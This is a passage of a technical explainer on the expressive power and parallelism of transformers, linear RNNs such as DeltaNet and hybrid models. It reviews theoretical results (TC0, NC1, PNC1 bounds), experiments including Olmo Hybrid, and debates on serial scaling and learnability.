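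Known results already gave a much coarser version. By the formula above, CoT(t) is inside TIME(t³), and by the time hierarchy theorem, Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, so transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose, for contradiction, that r^(1+ε) tokens solve no more problems than r tokens. They take a problem that takes r^(1+2ε) tokens and pad its input with dummy symbols, which makes the chain shorter relative to the input. The assumption then lets them shorten the chain, and the transformer can write the dummy symbols itself, so r^(1+2ε) tokens solve no more problems than r tokens either. Repeating the argument eventually contradicts the coarse result. The method does not work for chains shorter than the input, and it doesn't provide a natural problem that needs the extra tokens.

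The 2019 proof by Pérez and colleagues that transformers are Turing complete also relied on generated steps. It assumed unlimited precision, but this isn't essential. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision are Turing complete if their chain of thought can be as long as needed.

### Adding layers or blank tokens instead

Chain of thought is slow because the model must generate tokens one at a time. An alternative is to repeat a block of layers, with the same weights, more times for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that about log n repetitions, where n is the input length, are enough to recognize regular languages and solve graph connectivity.

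We can combine 1,024 rearrangements of five objects in ten rounds instead of applying them one at a time. Each round merges neighbouring pairs, leaving 512 rearrangements, then 256, and so on down to one. For graph connectivity, each round can double the length of the paths found so far. Under standard conjectures, a chain of thought must have more than logarithmically many tokens to solve these problems, and a fixed-depth network would need more than polynomial width.

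We can also use this result to estimate how large an input an ordinary, fixed-depth network can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to recognise regular languages on strings of up to 107 tokens, and connectivity in graphs of up to 128 nodes. With 80 layers, these sizes rise to about 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion nodes. Doubling the input size therefore takes about four more layers for regular languages and two for connectivity. A network may need fewer layers than these estimates. The theorem is asymptotic, and for problems as parallelisable as these, a deep network may never be given an input long enough for it to matter.

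The other alternative is padding, which appends blank tokens to the input. The model doesn't have to generate them, so it can process them all in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0. In the proof, the transformer evaluates a sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers. If the sentence has two variables that range over positions in a 100-token input, 10,000 blank tokens are enough to assign one to each pair of positions, and the transformer can check the sentence's conditions for all pairs at once.

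Padding alone cannot go beyond TC0. Also repeating a block of layers about log n times gives exactly TC1, the class of problems that threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Allowing any polylogarithmic number of repetitions gives exactly NC.

All of these methods remain highly parallel. For a 100,000-token input, log n is about 17, while a linear chain of thought takes 100,000 steps. But none of them solves a P-complete problem unless NC = P. As far as anyone knows, Horn-satisfiability requires a polynomial number of sequential steps. Padding is also less established in practice, and Merrill and Sabharwal report that attempts to use it have had mixed results.

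### What trained models do

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can compute, including the TC0 bound, on 19 tasks. For the TC0 bound, they counted tasks in the class as easy and the rest as hard. They ran three experiments and required 90% accuracy at the largest input size, after correcting for guessing.

In the first experiment, they trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples of each task, with input sizes from 8 to 256. In the second, they trained on sizes up to 32, tested on sizes up to 256, and tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. They also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. The TC0 predictions matched 10 of 19 outcomes in the first experiment, 8 of 16 in the second and 4 of 17 for the language models.

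The mismatches are consistent with TC0 as an upper bound, because each was a task in TC0 that the models failed to solve. Many seem to be failures of training. Eight-bit parity, for example, has only 256 possible inputs, yet accuracy on the training data was between 50% and 59%. The models also failed to learn to tell whether a graph contains a given edge until they received feedback on every edge.

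Under the TC0 bound, only directed and undirected graph connectivity were expected to be hard, and the models failed both. But this is weak support for the theorem, because the small transformers failed even on graphs with eight nodes, which an asymptotic limit can't explain. The experiments in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* are a better test because they varied depth. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the depth needed to train transformers on hard regular languages grew roughly as log n, in line with their theory.

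When Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size they tested, 128, including parity and both connectivity problems. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one retrieval task. This fits the results on chain of thought, although it doesn't show that a lack of expressive power had held the model back. The mathematical proofs that reasoning models found in 2026 don't contradict the theorem either, because those models generated long chains of thought and the theorem limits only a single forward pass.

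## Must every highly parallel architecture pay the same price, and does that limit scaling?

Merrill and Sabharwal argue informally for the parallelism tradeoff. They suggest that transformers are in TC0 because their designers made them highly parallel, so any model parallel enough to train at massive scale, "transformer or otherwise", will probably face similar restrictions.

Merrill and Sabharwal also mentioned that the limit might help learning, though they had no evidence for this. If a network can compute fewer functions, there are fewer wrong ones to search through during training.

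Whether the thesis holds depends on the problem. For P-complete problems, it follows almost entirely from the definitions. For problems between TC0 and NC, such as tracking five shuffled objects, it is a substantive claim, and later work has revised it.

### P-complete problems

NC is the class of problems solvable in polylogarithmic time on polynomially many processors. If an architecture's forward pass can run within those limits, every problem it solves in one pass is in NC. So if NC ≠ P, no such architecture, existing or future, can solve a P-complete problem in one pass, whatever its layers contain.

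The other premise, that large-scale training needs such a forward pass, is a claim about hardware and cost, and it still allows sequential computation during generation. Training text already exists, so a transformer can process all the tokens of a document at once during pretraining, even if it later generates text one token at a time. Chain of thought can therefore take a model past the limit without making pretraining sequential.

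### Early state-space models

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads tokens in order and keeps a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates after each token. Older RNNs use a nonlinear update, so step 1,000 has to wait for step 999. In a linear RNN, the update has the form

Sₜ = Aₜ·Sₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where S is the state, and the matrix A and the term b do not depend on earlier states. Linear updates are easy to merge. Doubling a number and adding 1, then tripling the result and adding 2, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 5. A computer can therefore merge updates in pairs, like the rearrangements of five objects, and get through n of them in about log n rounds.

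*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that S4 and Mamba, two early linear RNNs from a family called state-space models, have similar limits to transformers. Both had seemed to avoid the tradeoff because they train in parallel but carry a state forward. However, both are in TC0, and both struggled with state tracking in experiments. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each one only rescales the entries of the state. Diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, but tracking shuffled objects is difficult because the order of the shuffles matters.

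This was good evidence for the thesis, since a rather different parallel design was in the same class. But the same paper showed that a minimal change lets such models track state. The matrices must depend on the input and be able to mix entries of the state.

DeltaNet, a later linear RNN, multiplies its state by the matrix I − β·k·kᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number, both computed from the current token. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps two entries of the state. If β = 1, all its entries are ½, so it replaces both values with their average and erases the difference between them. The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. In 2025, Grazzi and colleagues showed that extending the range to 2, which allows negative eigenvalues, lets DeltaNet recognise parity at fixed precision.

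### From constant depth to logarithmic depth

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that linear RNNs that can do more than transformers are less parallel, as we might expect, but only slightly.

Merrill and Sabharwal's answer depends on how depth is measured. In TC0, a threshold gate counts as one step, however many inputs it has. Measured in two-input gates, which are closer to real hardware, a transformer already has logarithmic depth. They therefore treat logarithmic depth, rather than constant depth, as the limit of efficient parallel computation. NC1, which includes the problem of tracking five shuffled objects, is within that limit. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, the transformer gives up more expressive power than its parallelism requires.

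The main theorem places every linear RNN in PNC1, a complexity class between NC1 and L. A problem is in PNC1 if a logarithmic-depth circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers can solve it by checking whether the final result is positive. The table lists each architecture's class and its depths for contexts of 64K to 1M tokens.

| Architecture | Class | Depth in two-input gates | At 64K to 1M tokens |
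|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, S4, Mamba | Within TC0 | log n | 16 to 20 |
| Permutation-diagonal linear RNNs | NC1 | log n | 16 to 20 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | log n · log* n | about 48 to 60 |
| Nonlinear RNNs, log precision | L | (log n)² | 256 to 400 |
| Nonlinear RNNs, polynomial precision | P | More than any power of log n, if NC ≠ P | |

Every architecture below the first row can solve a complete problem for its class. A permutation-diagonal RNN can rearrange and rescale the entries of its state. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can do more, and with four layers either can multiply a long series of 3×3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and decide whether a given entry of the product is positive. This problem is PNC1-complete.

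The symbol log* n stands for the number of times we must take the logarithm of n to get 1 or less. The team puts it at 3 for these lengths, but it is 4 or 5 with the base-2 logarithms used for the other figures. All the depths leave out constant factors, so they indicate how depth grows but don't predict running times.

With known methods, nonlinear RNNs need much more depth to run in parallel. The L-complete problem they can solve is a simple version of graph connectivity, in which each node has at most one outgoing edge and the edges arrive in order of their starting nodes. Starting at node 1 with the edges 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 4→6, an RNN only has to store its current node. It moves to 3, ignores the second edge, moves to 5, and ignores the last. A parallel machine can use path doubling, which takes about log n rounds. Each round needs logarithmic depth to look up the next node among n possibilities,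 so the total depth is about (log n)². Nobody has found a substantially shallower method for any L-complete problem, or proved that none exists.

A nonlinear RNN needs polynomial precision to solve P-complete problems, because it has to store a growing amount of information in a fixed number of values. With log precision, it can only solve problems in L. Giving up parallelism is therefore not enough to solve Horn-satisfiability in one pass, because the RNN also needs a larger state.

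In a lay summary of *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, the team writes that the extra power of nonlinear RNNs "will always come with a parallelism cost". "Always" is a little strong for a result that rests on an unproved conjecture, but practical work so far fits the claim. Recent methods compute a nonlinear RNN in parallel by repeatedly approximating it with linear ones, and for well-behaved systems they also take about (log n)² time.

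The experimental results mostly matched the theory. The team trained models on inputs of size 1 to 100 and tested them on sizes up to 300. On the connectivity problem, every model did well at the training sizes, but only the nonlinear RNN stayed near perfect on larger graphs. On matrix multiplication, the nonlinear RNN, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did well, while transformers and Mamba did much worse.

The theory doesn't explain every detail. For example, Mamba's accuracy on ordinary integer matrices improved as the series got longer.

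### Olmo Hybrid

Linear RNNs have a fixed-size state, so they cannot look up an arbitrary item from a long enough list. Attention does this easily. Hybrid models combine attention layers with linear RNN layers.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve a problem that neither a transformer nor an RNN can solve alone. The problem is to predict the output of a program that stores a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables' values many times and then prints the bit at the position held by one of them. The recurrent layers can track the swaps, and an attention layer can look up the bit. A transformer cannot track the swaps if TC0 ≠ NC1, and an RNN cannot store the list if its state is too small.

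*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that the result for attention relies on an unproved conjecture. For models that write intermediate tokens, it gives lower bounds that do not rely on one.

To find out whether this matters for language, the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, its existing transformer. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers use sliding-window attention, which looks back only a limited distance. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also let old information fade, and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. The models have nearly the same number of parameters and train at about the same speed.

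The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens. It reached the same loss on Common Crawl web text with 35% fewer. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, it scored 85.0 at 64K tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. But the hybrid used a different method for extending its context. With Olmo 3's method it scored 76.9, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. At 4K tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid, whichever method the hybrid used.

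The hybrid did worse on some other evaluations. After pretraining it scored 17.1 on code, against 19.6 for Olmo 3, which is awkward for the theory because code is its main example. After a further stage of training, the hybrid was slightly ahead on code but still slightly behind on LBPP, a separate coding test.

The larger losses came after the team trained both models to follow instructions and reason. Merrill, Li and colleagues report that the final hybrid scored 10.2 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against 20.4 for Olmo 3, and 57.3 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, against 69.3. For the versions that reason at length before answering, the AIME gap was much smaller, at 55.2 against 57.6, and the hybrid was slightly ahead on BBH. The team suspects that training data prepared for Olmo 3 suits the hybrid less well, and found that the hybrid's scores were sensitive to rounding errors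 that build up in its recurrent state.

### Does expressive power explain the gains?

It isn't obvious why tracking swaps should help a model answer exam questions. The team's explanation builds on a 2023 theory by Michaud and colleagues, in which a language model learns a huge number of separate small tasks, each after seeing enough examples of it. The model's loss falls smoothly because it keeps learning rarer tasks.

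Merrill, Li and colleagues add that an architecture can express only some of these tasks. It can approximate the others with something like a large lookup table, but this may take more examples and parameters, and may work less well. A more expressive architecture would therefore learn more from the same data.

The usual formula for loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The theory predicts that greater expressive power can lower E, A or B, but leaves the exponents α and β unchanged. To test this, the team trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, they estimated B as 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. The other differences were not statistically clear.

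Because the exponent is so small, a model without the 12% reduction in B would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to match one with it, if the other terms are equal. The team's own projections range from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, although the larger sizes are well outside the range they tested. When they let the exponents vary, the uncertainty was too large to show a clear difference in any one coefficient.

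The formula can show that hybrids learn from fewer tokens, but not why. The most direct test of the explanation is to remove the negative eigenvalues from Gated DeltaNet, which should make it less expressive. Removing them made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them, where lower is better. The team acknowledges that this is "in potential disagreement with theory", but notes that Gated DeltaNet may be more expressive than a transformer even without negative eigenvalues.

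Hybrids that used Mamba2 instead of Gated DeltaNet give mixed evidence. The team groups Mamba with transformers in TC0, so the theory predicts no such advantage for these hybrids. They lost to the transformer at the largest size, 0.698 to 0.682, but beat it at all six smaller sizes, so recurrent layers seem to help for some other reason too. The team mentions more stable training as one possible reason. Another is that a recurrent layer can carry information from the start of a document, which is too far back for the sliding-window layer it replaces to reach.

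The experiments provide good evidence for hybrids but weak evidence that expressive power explains their advantage. Other developers have adopted hybrids without negative eigenvalues, the change meant to make them more expressive, in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. Hybrids are also attractive because they save memory. In the Olmo configuration, a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB while generating text, compared with 512 MiB for a full attention layer at 32K tokens.

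### The case for scaling serial computation

Hybrids can do more with roughly the same amount of parallelism, but they still can't solve P-complete problems in one pass unless NC = P. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and physical simulation, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They describe their hypothesis as similar to the parallelism tradeoff, which concerns what parallel models cannot do. The hypothesis adds that much of what we want from AI falls in that category.

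Some of Liu and colleagues' examples are well founded. Rule 110, a row of cells that update according to eight rules, can carry out any computation, and predicting its state after n steps is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can also simulate a computer. The argument is looser for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues note that solving a school word problem resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete in general. But a word problem with eight steps has a fixed, small depth, so a deep enough network might solve it in one pass. They acknowledge that their arguments are about the worst case, and that a parallel method may solve most practical instances or approximate the answer well enough.

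They also cite experiments in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens across four mathematics benchmarks. This shows that extra sequential steps are useful. But voting is a crude way to use parallel computation because the separate attempts never share partial results, so a better parallel method might close some of the gap.

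Repeated steps don't always add serial power. Diffusion models produce an output by removing noise from it many times, but Liu and colleagues prove that if each step uses a network in TC0, the whole process can solve only problems in TC0, however many steps it takes. The proof assumes that the network has learned its denoising task well and that the size of the output does not grow with the problem.

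If the hypothesis is right, current hardware is also an obstacle, because it is built for parallel work. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) explores models that work serially and describes them as close to the worst case for this hardware. Better software can reduce the overhead, but little can be done about how running time grows with sequence length. Liu and colleagues recommend investing in faster, lower-latency processors rather than only in more processors.

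Chain of thought already lets developers scale serial computation, so the tradeoff has not limited scaling overall, but it does affect how much time and hardware scaling requires. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate answers before it can learn from them, which brings sequential generation back into training. Merrill, Li and colleagues call this the bottleneck. They estimate that Olmo 3 7B would take 10.5 hours on 32 GPUs to generate about 1.7 million answers with a 1K-token context, and 769 hours on 96 GPUs with a 32K-token context. The increase is partly because attention needs more memory as the context grows.

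### Is learnability the real constraint?

A sceptic could accept all the theorems and still doubt that expressive power is what limits models. Training often fails to find weights that would solve a task, even when they exist. For instance, transformers can express parity, but the small ones that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not learn it. Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, treats what an architecture can represent and what it can learn as separate questions.

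The separation also applies to size. Bhattamishra proves that a transformer can be exponentially smaller than a recurrent model for some tasks, and that the reverse holds for others. An architecture may therefore be able to express a task in principle but need far too many parameters to do so, a limit that complexity class membership alone would not show.

The objection is strong for short inputs and for tasks inside TC0, where the theorem predicts no failure. It is weaker for tasks outside TC0, because better training cannot help if no weights solve the task. The eigenvalue experiment supports the objection, since a change that should have reduced expressive power barely affected the loss. The matrix multiplication experiments are evidence against it, because the models that failed were the ones the theory predicts should fail.

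Merrill has responded by making expressive power a design goal. The *Olmo Hybrid* report sets out an "Expressivity Thesis", credited to Merrill's 2025 work, under which an architecture should be as expressive as possible while remaining trainable and scalable. This nearly reverses the 2023 suggestion that a narrower hypothesis space might be an advantage. Merrill, Li and colleagues now argue that we can rely on training to find a good solution in a larger space, since deep networks seem to be inherently biased toward simple ones.

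Merrill's view of the tradeoff itself has changed less. By 2026 Merrill and colleagues no longer expected every equally parallel model to share the transformer's limits, and they argued that transformers fall short of the frontier between expressive power and parallelism. They still hold that a model able to solve every problem in P could not train efficiently on long sequences, assuming NC ≠ P. Nonlinear RNNs fall between transformers and such a model, and Merrill, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether their extra power is worth the extra factor of log n in running time.
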